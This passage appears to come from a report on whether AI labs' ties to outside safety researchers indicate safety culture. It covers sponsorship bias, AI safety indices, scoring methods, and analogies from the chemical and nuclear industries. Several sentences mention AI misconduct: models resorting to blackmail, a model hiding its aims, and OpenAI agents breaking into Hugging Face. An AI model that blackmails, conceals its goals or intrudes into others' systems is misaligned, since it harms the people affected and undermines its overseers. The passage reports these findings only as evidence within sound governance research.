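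Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared trials of the same psychiatric drugs against the same rivals to separate the effect of funding from the effect of choosing which drugs to compare. The antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded solely by its maker, Wyeth, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Across all the drugs, a drug looked 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial. Oostrom also found that companies do test better drugs and pick weaker comparisons, so both sides of the dispute are partly right.

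Most of the 49% gap came from selective publication. Trials were more likely to be published if the maker's drug did well, and the gap shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials. It was also smaller after 2005, when medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance. Differences in dose, trial length or patients explained little of the gap.

The effect doesn't appear everywhere. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* found almost no link between company involvement and the size of a treatment's effect in cardiovascular trials. But companies had funded 88% of those trials, so there were few others to compare them with.

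Assessors of AI labs should therefore pay particular attention to who controls publication. The effect may not be the same size for AI labs as in medicine, because a drug company wants its drug to look good, whereas a lab that pays for safety tests may want both to look good and to find faults before its customers do.

### The tobacco comparison

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. According to the paper, tobacco companies wanted to appear socially responsible, influence universities' decisions, influence what scientists studied, and find academics who would help them. By 1986 the industry's research council could boast of spending over $130 million on independent research, which had produced nearly 2,600 papers. Most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco, and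 the people in charge rejected proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous.

For the modern half of the comparison, the Abdallas looked at computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Among those who had written about AI ethics and whose funding they could determine, 19 of 33, or 58%, had received money from large technology companies. The same tables show that 48 of 83 professors working on AI in general, also 58%, had received such funding. Companies seem to fund AI professors at these universities whether or not they write about ethics, so the figures don't suggest that companies singled out potential critics.

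Williams (2021), in *The paper has been very divisive*, reports that academics at one conference rejected the Abdallas' paper as "conspiratorial". That is somewhat unfair, because the Abdallas do not claim that technology companies intend to corrupt research. They point out that the tobacco companies' intentions came to light only through litigation, and argue that money can bias research even if companies don't intend it to. A better objection is that they chose the comparison with tobacco partly to exploit people's disgust at it, which isn't evidence. They also concede that technology has brought large benefits and that its harms are harder to establish than those of smoking.

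Another difference is that the tobacco council would not fund research that started from the dangers of smoking, whereas fellows funded by Anthropic published evidence that leading models, including Anthropic's own, would resort to blackmail. This doesn't prove that the labs' funding has no influence on research, since the tobacco industry paid for plenty of good science too. The comparison is most useful as a reason to ask what share of a lab's grants goes to the research that could hurt it most.

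### Would untied researchers find more?

Defenders of close ties reply that outsiders without access cannot study the most advanced models at all. Abdalla and Abdalla largely accept this, and describe critical work as nearly impossible unless companies open up systems they protect as trade secrets. The defenders' claim is too strong, because anyone can test a released product or retrain a model whose weights are public. But outsiders without access can't examine an unreleased model, its raw reasoning, or the software that monitors it inside the lab.

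Researchers with access have also produced some of the most damaging findings. Greenblatt used his employee-level access to Anthropic's models to show that one of them could hide its aims, and the three investigators at OpenAI revealed how many agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. An assessor who dismissed all research by people with ties to labs would lose this evidence.

These cases show that access doesn't always silence people. They can't show how often it does, because the public doesn't see findings that a researcher dropped or a lab blocked. The labs also decided whom to admit, and OpenAI limited what its investigators could ask. The Abdallas propose legislation to force companies to admit unaffiliated academics, who then wouldn't need a company's goodwill. Bak-Coleman and colleagues reject a complete separation of industry and academia because collaboration gives researchers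 data they couldn't otherwise get.

### Four tests for capture

The four routes leave different traces, so an assessor can sometimes tell them apart.

| Route | Tied researchers compared with others | The same researcher before and after the tie |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing friendly researchers | Report fewer faults | No change |
| Steering topics | Study different questions | Topics change, but findings on a given question don't |
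| Controlling data or publication | Report fewer faults where the lab controls the data or approves the text | Fewer faults in that work, but not in other work |
| Self-censorship | Criticise their own lab less, but not other labs | Criticism of that lab falls |

The assessor can adapt Oostrom's method by comparing tests of the same model for the same fault by researchers with and without ties to its developer. Both groups' results on other labs' models provide a baseline. Suppose tied researchers report serious faults in 30% of their tests of the lab's models and 45% of their tests of other labs' models, while untied researchers report them in 40% and 45%. Both groups report fewer faults in this lab's models, so the models may be safer, but that wouldn't explain why the gap is 10 percentage points larger for tied researchers.

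The comparison is fair only if both groups have equally deep access to the model. A tied researcher who can see a model's reasoning should find more faults than someone who can't, and this advantage could conceal a bias. The comparison also requires many tests. If independent tests found faults half the time and ties changed the results by as much as sponsorship does in Cochrane's review, an assessor would need about 200 separate tests in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With fewer tests, it is better to compare pairs of reports on the same model.

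**Track topics before and after funding.** The assessor sorts each researcher's papers into categories chosen in advance, such as faults in models, companies' decisions and basic theory. The papers come from the three years before the researcher applied for funding and the three years after they received it. The first period ends at the application because researchers may change topics to improve their chances. Ideally, whoever sorts the papers doesn't know who received money. Applicants who narrowly missed the same grant make a good comparison group, because their papers would also reflect any change across the whole field. If papers about companies' decisions fall from 30% to 10% of the funded researchers' output, and from 30% to 25% of the comparison group's, funding is associated with an extra drop of 15 percentage points.

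Evaluators should search for criticism that researchers with ties to a lab have published, including blog posts and testimony to legislators as well as papers. They should separate criticism of a model from criticism of the company, because a researcher might report a dozen faults in a lab's models but never question its decision to release them. Silence has several possible causes, including a confidentiality agreement or a lack of anything to criticise, so evaluators could also use an anonymous survey to ask researchers whether they have dropped or softened a finding to protect their access. The survey should include people who no longer work with the lab, because they have less to lose.

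When someone with a recorded tie to a lab writes a paper about that lab, the assessor notes whether the paper discloses the tie. In the social media study, about 41% of papers with a tie disclosed it. A missing disclosure doesn't prove concealment. Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2025) describe authors who named a company as a funder and still declared no competing interests, apparently because they didn't think the money counted. But missing disclosures weaken the comparison of findings, because an assessor who overlooks a tie will count a tied researcher as untied and make the two groups look more alike than they are.

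## Combining the measures into a profile or a score

An assessor who records a lab's joint papers, placements, grants, events and testing agreements ends up with a dozen or more figures in different units. Most readers simply want to know which lab does best. The AI Safety Index is the main attempt to answer that question, and support for outside research is one of its 37 indicators.

### How the index grades support for outsiders

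For the Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, mostly from public documents. It also sent them a survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six domains, though not every expert graded every domain. A company's score in each domain is the average of the experts' grades, and its overall score is the average of those six scores.

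The indicator "Supporting External Safety Research" belongs to the Existential Safety domain, along with a company's strategy for extreme risks, its monitoring of its own models and its published safety research. It covers mentoring, funding and deep access, which is access beyond what customers get. The experts received this evidence:

| Company | Mentoring | Funding | Deep access |
|---|---|---|---|
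| Anthropic | Own fellowship; MATS | Credits, usually $1,000 | A very few pre-release testing partners |
| OpenAI | MATS, jointly with Anthropic | $7.5M to the Alignment Project; credits up to $1,000 | Trusted outside assessors |
| Google DeepMind | MATS | A fund of $5M–$15M a year | Possible for the fund's recipients |
| Meta | None found | None found | Pre-release access for testers of Muse Spark |
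| DeepSeek | None found | None found | Open weights, including versions saved during training |
| Alibaba Cloud, Mistral, Z.ai | None found | None found | Open weights |
| xAI | None found | None found | None found |

The experts graded the domain as a whole, not each indicator separately, and gave each indicator whatever weight they thought it deserved. If all four indicators had counted equally, support for outsiders would have made up a quarter of the domain grade and about 4% of the overall grade. The real weight could have been higher, or close to zero. The grading scale for the domain runs from a comprehensive strategy with quantitative safeguards (A) to no credible strategy (F), with no mention of outside research.

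The indicator evidently had some influence on the grades. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+ in the domain, Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six companies got an F. The institute explains that the top three did better only because of their research records and their support for external researchers. But it keeps individual experts' grades confidential, so readers can't work out how much that support contributed.

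An expert using discretion can ignore a $1,000 credit grant and give a lot of weight to an awkward testing agreement, whereas a formula can do so only if its designer thought of it beforehand. But two experts may be grading different things, a tension the institute acknowledges. Separate scores for separate elements are easier to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' policies this way, so a reader can see that all of them got less than 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate.

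Letter grades add some false precision. The index uses the American university scale, on which 2.0 is a C and 2.3 is a C+, and its published scores are consistent with rounding down. OpenAI's 2.28 is therefore a C, which is the grade the scorecard gives, although the results text gives a C+. A full letter higher from one expert in one domain could have been enough to raise OpenAI to a C+.

### What the index leaves out or counts twice

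A reader has to look in several places to learn about a lab's ties. Outside testing, independent review of safety evaluations and rewards for reporting faults are all in the Risk Assessment domain. Meta's pre-release access for testers counts there and again as deep access under Existential Safety. Joint papers don't count as ties anywhere, because the institute doesn't separate papers with outside authors in its tally of safety papers.

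The Winter 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index had found external reviews "far from independent". New survey questions on testers' financial, governance and commercial ties let the institute record the amount of outside testing a company arranges and the testers' independence as separate measures. Only OpenAI and Google DeepMind described their testers' ties. Google DeepMind said it checks testers' independence before hiring them, pays them for their time, and has measures to ensure that payment never depends on their conclusions. The institute still treats payment by both companies as a constraint on independence. An assessor could reasonably take either view, but should apply the same one to every lab.

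The institute says it bases the index on public information and has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful. When a company publishes little, the institute often can't tell whether its practices are poor or merely secret. It also warns that its focus on documented practices "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture". Quoting the overall grade as a measure of safety culture therefore goes beyond what the institute claims for it.

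Comparing editions is also risky. In its Summer 2025 sheet, the Future of Life Institute counted the public weights of two older or smaller models, xAI's Grok-1 and Google DeepMind's Gemma 3, as a form of deep access. It also counted a service that let any OpenAI customer retrain a model. The 2026 sheet lists none of these, and the institute does not indicate that the companies had withdrawn them. xAI went from some listed access to none, but this may be only because the institute changed what it counted. To measure a trend, an assessor has to rescore the old evidence under the new rule.

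### AI Lab Watch's fixed weights

AI Lab Watch (2025), a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman, gives each of its seven categories a fixed, published weight. One category, "Boosting safety research", combines a company's own published safety research with the model access and mentoring it provides to outsiders. In July 2025, when the category's weight was 14%, Anthropic scored 68% on it, Google DeepMind 56%, OpenAI 37%, Meta 28%, Microsoft 15%, DeepSeek 8% and xAI 0%.

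Because the weights are public, anyone can check how they affect the scores. Meta's overall score was 5%, which put it fourth of seven. It scored 28% in this category, which has a weight of 14%, and almost nothing elsewhere. The category therefore contributed 3.9 points (0.14 × 28) out of about 4.6, or roughly 85% of Meta's total. Without it, Meta would have fallen behind xAI. A category with a modest weight can have this much influence because influence also depends on how much companies differ in the category, and most companies scored close to zero in most of the others.

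The category has the same weakness as the index's domain, since a lab that publishes a lot but helps no outside researchers could still do well. Stein-Perlman's earlier list, *AI labs can boost external safety research*, is more useful for recording ties. It separates access, credits, mentoring, published research and the release of other research materials, and records what each company had done by 2024. OpenAI, for example, had shared GPT-4 with a few safety researchers before its release.

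### How the weights change the ranking

Suppose three labs have the following ties. All the figures are invented.

| | Lab P | Lab Q | Lab R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentoring, person-months a year | 400 | 100 | 200 |
| Grants, $ million a year | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| Deep access, researcher-weeks a year | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Employees | 4,000 | 8,000 | 1,000 |

The simplest method is to count the kinds of support each lab offers. All three labs offer all three kinds, so they tie, and the count would be the same even if Lab R's grants totaled $1,000 instead of $2 million.

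To use the amounts, the assessor has to put them on the same scale. A common way is to divide each figure by the highest in its row and multiply by 100. Lab P then scores 100 for mentoring, 40 for grants and 25 for access. The total is a weighted average of the three scores.

| Weights | Lab P | Lab Q | Lab R | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 55 | 58 | 57 | Q, R, P |
| Half on mentoring | 66 | 50 | 55 | P, R, Q |
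| Half on grants | 51 | 69 | 48 | Q, P, R |
| Half on access | 48 | 56 | 68 | R, Q, P |

Each lab comes first under at least one set of weights and last under another. The signalling argument is a reason to give access more weight than mentoring, because access is riskier for a lab with something to hide, but it doesn't determine whether access should count twice as much or ten times as much.

A less obvious fault of scaling by the highest figure is that a lab's score depends on which other labs are in the table. Suppose a fourth lab joins with $40 million in grants and no more mentoring or access than the others. The other labs' scores for grants fall to a quarter of what they were. Under equal weights, Lab R now has 52, Lab P 45 and Lab Q 33, so Lab Q drops from first of the original three to last, although none of them has changed anything. An assessor could prevent this by setting fixed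 targets, such as full marks for 40 researcher-weeks of access. The index avoids the problem by grading against absolute standards.

Adjusting for size changes the result again. Per 1,000 employees, Lab R has 200 person-months of mentoring, $2 million in grants and 40 researcher-weeks of access. It beats both other labs on all three measures, so it comes first under any weights. The unadjusted figures are better for judging how much help outside researchers get, and the adjusted ones for judging how high a priority the lab gives them. However, adjusted figures can make a tiny company look better than it should, because one visitor to a lab of 50 people counts as much as 80 visitors to a lab of 4,000.

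### Missing data and open weights

Now suppose Lab R does not disclose its mentoring. With equal weights and no adjustment for size, the assessor can score the missing measure as zero, which gives Lab R a total of 40 and puts it last. Or the assessor can average the two known scores, which gives 60 and puts it first. If Lab R mentors no more than Lab P, its true total is between 40 and 73.

Scoring missing figures as zero encourages labs to disclose, but it treats a secretive lab as an inactive one. Averaging only the known figures lets a lab improve its score by hiding its worst one. The best course is to publish the range of possible scores and record why the figure is missing. A lab that says it has no grant programme, a lab that ignored the question, and a lab for which a search found nothing need different entries. The index's wording, such as "No dedicated external safety research grant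 program identified", is suitably careful, but an expert in a hurry may read it as a zero. A company that doesn't answer the survey can also lose points twice, because answering is a separate indicator in the Information Sharing domain.

Open weights are harder to classify. The institute describes the weights that Alibaba Cloud, Mistral and Z.ai publish as "de facto deep access" in its 2026 sheet, and there is a good case for this. Anyone who downloads a model can retrain it and examine its internal calculations, which most invited testers can't do, and the company can't edit the results or end the access. For a researcher who studies how models work, this may be more useful than two weeks with an unreleased model.

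Open weights are weak evidence of safety culture, though. A company may publish them to win users, and it can do so without dealing with any safety researchers. Outsiders also learn nothing from them about unreleased models or how the company monitors its systems. Stein-Perlman counted Meta's and Google DeepMind's open models as help for researchers, but added that releasing weights would probably become dangerous as models grew more powerful, so a company might gain credit for openness and lose credit for safety for the same release.

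Whether open weights count as access can determine a ranking. If Lab Q published its weights and the assessor gave it full marks for access, its total under equal weights would rise from 58 to 75. It would even beat Lab R when access counts for half of the total. In the actual index, crediting open weights made no visible difference, since all four companies that received the credit got an F in the domain, as did xAI. It is better to give open weights their own column and reserve "deep access" for access that a lab grants to particular people.

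### Checking the entry for Google DeepMind

The largest sum in the evidence on funding is the $5 million to $15 million a year that Google DeepMind's AI Safety Research Fund supposedly distributes. The institute's link for this goes to a third-party directory, aisecurityandsafety.org, rather than to the company. Three web searches in late 2026 found no announcement of the fund by Google DeepMind. Granted AI, another grants directory, has removed its listing for a fund of nearly the same name because it could not confirm it against an official source.

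The fund may still exist, since a company can give money without announcing it, and Granted AI notes that the programme may have a different name. But the joint call for research on interacting AI agents, which Google DeepMind announced on 11 June 2026, is a poor match. It came eight days after the index's cut-off, had a single deadline in August, and involved several partners, whereas the index describes a fund that accepts applications all year and covers different subjects, such as understanding models' internal workings. Under "Mentoring and Funding", the institute's Summer 2025 sheet listed only mentoring for Google DeepMind.

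The uncertainty affects more than one cell of the table, because the entry for deep access also depends on the fund. It could also affect the overall grade. If the fund led every expert to rate Google DeepMind one full letter higher on this indicator, and the four indicators in the domain counted equally, removing the fund would lower the company's overall score from 2.01 to 1.97 and its grade from a C to a C−. The experts may have given the fund no weight at all, but no one can check this from the published grades.

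Other entries are incomplete. The indicator lists only OpenAI as a backer of the Alignment Project, though the UK AI Security Institute also lists Anthropic. It also omits the AI Safety Fund, whose backers include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to the Frontier Model Forum. The sheet therefore leaves out a documented Google contribution to outside safety research, even though it includes a much larger one that seems to have no documentation.

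An assessor should trace every large sum to the company that pays it or to a recipient. If that fails, the assessor should mark the entry "unconfirmed" and compute the results with and without it. The assessor should then ask Google DeepMind about the sum and ask the directory where its figures came from.

### A profile or one score

The best argument for a profile, which reports each measure separately, is that readers can interpret each figure by itself. A figure such as forty researcher-weeks of access describes the lab, while a total score of 57 partly reflects the assessor's judgement. When Stein-Perlman launched the current version of his scorecard in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, one commenter asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% was supposed to mean. Stein-Perlman himself endorses the site's words more than its numbers and says the weights are largely judgement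 calls. A profile also prevents a large grant from offsetting a lab's refusal to let anyone examine an unreleased model.

The main argument for a single score is that few people will study eight measures for nine companies, and those who don't will rely on reputation instead. Stein-Perlman defended his percentages as much better than nothing, and argued that more cautious designs would convey less. One of the site's designers added that readers can use the numbers to decide where to look, usually at the categories where companies differ most or score very badly. A profile is also easy for labs to exploit, because each can advertise the measure on which it does best. Lab P could truthfully claim to be first for mentoring, Lab Q first for funding and Lab R first for access. If a score's formula is published, critics at least have something specific to challenge.

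News coverage suggests that a short profile can reach the public too. Kulp's *It's 'kind of jarring'* (2025) reported on the Winter 2025 index under a headline about companies' existential safety grades rather than their overall grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also identified existential safety as the industry's weakest domain. A news story can probably use at most about four to six separate grades.

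The profile should therefore come first, and any ranking should show the range of positions each lab could take under different reasonable weights. Before adjusting for size, Labs P, Q and R could each rank anywhere from first to third, so the assessor should not rank them on the unadjusted figures. After the adjustment, Lab R ranks first whatever the weights, and the assessor can report that. On the index's evidence, Anthropic and OpenAI rank ahead of xAI under any weights, because the institute found no mentoring, funding or deep access at xAI. The order of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind depends on how much a fellowship counts relative to a grant, and on whether Google DeepMind's fund is real.

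## Testing whether ties predict safety practice

Ties are a useful sign of safety culture only if labs with more of them later behave more safely. No published study appears to have tested this for AI labs. Public data on nine companies show a strong correlation between ties and safety grades, but several other things could explain it. Research on chemical plants and nuclear power stations suggests that any real link is probably much weaker.

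### What a valid test needs

A valid test measures ties before safety practice. It also takes the two measures from different documents, because otherwise a lab that publishes a lot will score well on both, even if its ties have nothing to do with its conduct.

The test also needs enough labs. With nine companies, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true correlation is about 0.8 or higher. Detecting a correlation of 0.3, which would be respectable in workplace research, takes about 85 companies. Following the same labs for several years helps, but less than the number of observations suggests, because a lab changes little in a few months.

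The analysis needs to control for company size because a big company can afford both a fellowship programme and long safety tests. Public scrutiny can distort the result in either direction. A lab that is often in the news may admit more outside researchers and also behave more carefully because regulators are watching, which would make ties look more informative than they are. But journalists will also uncover more of its mistakes, which would make ties look less informative.

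### Nine companies in the 2026 index

The Future of Life Institute's index has enough data for a crude test. Each company gets one point for each kind of help it gives outside researchers (mentoring, funding and deep access). Open weights don't count. The assessor compares this tie score with the company's grades in two domains. Risk Assessment covers how a company tests its models for dangerous abilities. Current Harms covers benchmark results, privacy, watermarking, past incidents and military use.

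| Company | Tie score | Risk Assessment | Current Harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | 3 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1 | D+ | D− |
| Z.ai | 0 | F | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | F | C− |
| xAI | 0 | D− | F |
| DeepSeek | 0 | F | D− |
| Mistral | 0 | F | F |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to +1 for identical ones. Companies with equal scores share the average of the ranks they occupy. If *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are a company's ranks on the two measures, and 5 is the average of nine ranks, the correlation is

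ρ = Σ(*a*ᵢ − 5)(*b*ᵢ − 5) / √[Σ(*a*ᵢ − 5)² × Σ(*b*ᵢ − 5)²].

This gives 48/√(48 × 53), or 0.95, for Risk Assessment and 40.5/√(48 × 58), or 0.77, for Current Harms. Chance is unlikely to explain either result. Only 8 of the 504 ways to distribute these tie scores among the nine companies would match the Current Harms grades this well.

The 0.95 correlation partly reflects overlap between the two measures, because three of the six Risk Assessment indicators also concern outsiders. The same panel also graded both domains, so an expert impressed by a company's fellowships may have graded it more generously elsewhere. Axios pointed out that several panel members are well known for their concerns about advanced AI. They may think better of companies that work closely with researchers who share those concerns.

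Current Harms is a better test, since little of its evidence involves ties and four of its nine indicators are benchmarks that other organisations designed. But its 0.77 correlation with the tie score comes entirely from the gap between the top three companies and the rest. Among the other six, the correlation is exactly zero. Meta is the only one of them with a point for ties, and it has the same grade as DeepSeek, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got higher grades with no points. The tie score also can't explain differences between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, because all three have the maximum.

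Almost anything that sets those three companies apart would produce a similar correlation, as other measures from the same index show.

| Measure | Correlation with Risk Assessment | Correlation with Current Harms |
|---|---|---|
| Tie score | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Tie score without Google DeepMind's unconfirmed fund | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Tie score with open weights as deep access | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Number of safety papers since 2023 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
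| Whether the company answered the survey | 0.69 | 0.70 |

Whether a company answered a questionnaire predicts Current Harms nearly as well as the tie score does, and its number of safety papers predicts it better. Holding the number of papers constant lowers the correlation between ties and Current Harms to −0.05. That control may be too strict, because a real commitment to safety could produce both papers and ties, but nine companies are too few to tell reliably.

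The treatment of open weights also makes a large difference to the correlations. Mistral told Axios that the index's approach penalises open models such as its own. Giving Mistral and the three Chinese companies a point for their open weights raises the correlation with Current Harms to 0.88 but lowers the one with Risk Assessment to 0.71.

These figures can't show whether ties predict later safety practice, because the evidence on ties and the evidence on practice both stop on 3 June 2026. In July 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI, which has the maximum tie score, broke into Hugging Face. A test of prediction would count later incidents like this one, though a single incident doesn't refute a correlation.

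### Four weakened pledges

A promise to stop development if a model becomes too dangerous is expensive to keep, especially if competitors carry on, so whether a lab keeps it should be a good test of the lab's priorities. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped such promises. These are also the only four companies that scored any points for ties.

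| Company | Earlier promise | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its safety measures fall behind | Delay as needed, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| OpenAI | Deploy only models with "medium" risk or less after safeguards | Halt development at the "critical" level until it has specified safeguards; may adjust requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
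| Google DeepMind | Put deployment or development on hold | No commitment |
| Meta | Stop development at the critical threshold; no release at the high threshold | Develop or deploy with mitigations |

The match between ties and weakened pledges counts less against ties than it appears to, because DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral have never published a safety framework of their own and so had no comparable pledge to weaken. xAI is the only company with a framework and no recorded ties. It still promises to shut down a system fully until it has a more targeted response, but the institute's reviewers considered its thresholds "effectively non-binding", and one company is too few to serve as a control group.

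OpenAI rewrote its pledge in April 2025, ten months before it promised money to the Alignment Project, so a tie score that counts that promise could not have predicted the change. A proper test would use only the ties OpenAI had before April 2025.

Anthropic defends its change by arguing that catastrophic risk depends on what several developers do, and that strict measures by one company alone could be counterproductive. A lab that cared about safety could sincerely believe this, though it could also be a convenient argument for a lab that wanted to keep up with its competitors. An assessor should also record publicly weakening a promise separately from secretly breaking one. Even so, the three companies with the most ties all weakened their commitments to stop regardless of what competitors do. This is evidence against treating ties as a sign that a lab will accept a competitive disadvantage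 for safety.

### The White House commitments

Whether companies have kept their promises would be a better outcome to test against than the wording of new ones. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on the eight voluntary commitments that the White House obtained in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%. Companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, averaging 17%.

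Like the index, the study relies on what companies disclose, so the 17% could reflect secrecy as much as neglect. A company might have good security reasons to say little about how it protects its weights.

Still, this study offers the best available outcome for a test. An assessor could reconstruct each company's ties at the time it made the commitments and compare them with its 2025 score. The assessor would have to remove from the score the commitments that concern outsiders, such as having external experts test models. The companies also had different lengths of time to comply, because seven signed in July 2023 and the others joined later. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* lists the first seven as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. With 16 companies, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.65, which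 is still strong.

### What membership meant in the chemical industry

The American chemical industry has a much longer record of voluntary safety measures. In 1989 its main trade association created Responsible Care, which all members had to adopt. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Responsible Care called for more than 100 management practices but set no targets for emissions. Companies assessed their own progress, and the association had never expelled one for falling short.

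King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They had data on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms because American law requires plants to report their toxic emissions. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business.

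Members tended to be larger and better known than other companies, and dirtier than others in their industry. Companies with poor records had more to gain from joining, because membership made it harder for outsiders to distinguish them from clean ones.

Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was small, at 0.045 a year on a scale where the standard deviation of annual changes was about 0.4. In a second model, which compared each company with itself over time, the difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant. After 1990, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by only about 2 among members. Emissions across the industry still fell by almost half over the period, so an observer who looked only at members would have seen progress and might have credited the programme.

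King and Lenox acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, add that few plants changed membership status during the study, so it is hard to learn much by comparing a company with itself over time. They tried to separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining by using factors that influenced a company's decision to join but not pollution at the plant being studied, such as regulations affecting its other plants. They found no reduction in pollution on average. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution rose by 7% to 9% relative to that of similar plants.

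The results for accidents were very different. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that Responsible Care prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a 69% reduction. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents prevented.

The smaller figure is easier to believe. In slides for the same research, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, members actually had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year and non-members had 1.12. For the 69% reduction to be right, members would have had 4.31 without the programme, almost four times the non-members' rate. The same method implies that they would have had 6.70 accidents of the types most relevant to the programme, which is impossible because those accidents are a subset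 of the 4.31. The programme may well have prevented accidents, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

A voluntary programme might reduce accidents but not pollution because managers can prevent some accidents by paying more attention to safety, and the company then saves on insurance and legal claims. Reducing pollution often takes expensive equipment and brings the company less benefit. If the same applies to AI labs, ties might predict cheap precautions, such as fixing a fault that an outsider reports, better than expensive ones, such as delaying a release.

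The Responsible Care programme made third-party certification mandatory in 2005. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, examined 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically significant effect of certification on accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so this result does not rule out a modest benefit.

Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company harmed other companies more after a major industry crisis, and less once the industry had set up a body to regulate itself. So a voluntary programme can protect its members' reputations even if their plants don't become cleaner.

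Responsible Care is most relevant to ties that any lab can form on its own terms, such as joining an industry body or signing a voluntary accord. It is less relevant to a contract that lets an outsider publish damaging findings, which a poor performer would have more reason to avoid. Researchers could also check what Responsible Care members did by using legally required emissions data. There is no equivalent data for AI labs, so a lab with poor practices could benefit from its ties for longer before anyone noticed those practices.

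### Surveys of safety culture

Researchers in other industries often measure safety culture by asking employees how much their organisation values safety. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) summarises reviews that pooled many such surveys. Workplaces with better survey results tended to have fewer accidents and injuries, with correlations from −0.22 to −0.39, so survey results accounted for about 5% to 15% of the variation in accident rates. The correlations with safe behaviour were stronger, at 0.43 to 0.61, but employees had reported that behaviour themselves.

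These correlations do not show whether the attitudes or the injuries came first. Good attitudes may prevent injuries, but an injury may also lower employees' opinion of their employer's attitude to safety. Studies that follow workplaces over time have produced mixed results. In one five-year study, attitudes to safety in work groups predicted how motivated their members were to work safely, and motivation influenced behaviour. Behaviour predicted accidents in the following year, but the original attitudes did not. Another study found that group attitudes predicted minor injuries over the next five months. A third, of 13 offshore oil and gas installations, found correlations in the expected direction, but they were not statistically significant with so few installations.

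In a larger study, Morrow and colleagues surveyed staff at 63 American nuclear plant sites, 97% of those in operation, in the summer of 2010 and received 2,876 usable responses. They compared each site's average survey score with 11 measures of its performance in 2010 and again in 2011. These measures came from the nuclear regulator and an industry body, so the employees who rated a site's culture did not also rate its performance.

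| Measure | Correlation in 2010 | Correlation in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Safety concerns reported to the regulator | −0.21 | −0.36 |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36 | −0.22 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Production lost through unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31 |
| Workplace accidents | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Sites with better survey results generally performed better. Across all 11 measures, the average correlation was −0.26 in the year of the survey and −0.27 a year later. Seven of the 2011 correlations were statistically significant. These correlations are encouraging for forecasting safety from culture, but they can't show that culture caused the later results. For example, a site with old equipment might have had unhappy employees and frequent shutdowns in both years.

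The nuclear study is a useful benchmark because it measured culture much more directly than an outside assessor of AI labs could. Suppose ties correlate at 0.5 with a lab's real safety culture, and culture correlates at 0.27 with the following year's practice. If ties have no other connection with practice, they would correlate with it at 0.5 × 0.27, or about 0.14. Reliably detecting a correlation that weak would take more than 400 independent observations. So even if ties are a fairly good sign of culture, they may be a poor guide to what a particular lab will do next.

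The link between safety culture and safety practice could be stronger at AI labs than at nuclear plants. One regulator sets detailed rules for all American nuclear plants, which probably limits how much their practices vary. Labs have more freedom, so differences in culture may have more influence on what they do. But labs also change faster, so last year's survey could be out of date if a lab has since doubled its staff. A lab could let an outside body survey its staff anonymously, which would show whether ties reflect culture at all.

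### A study that would be worth running

A better study would track each lab every quarter. It could start in the third quarter of 2023, when the first companies made their White House commitments, and would cover 14 quarters by the end of 2026. The assessor would reconstruct each lab's ties from dated records, and people who had not seen those records would score three outcomes.

| Outcome | Measure | Main difficulty |
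|---|---|---|
| Testing time | Days the lab spends on its own safety tests between finishing a model and releasing it | A quarter without a release has no figure |
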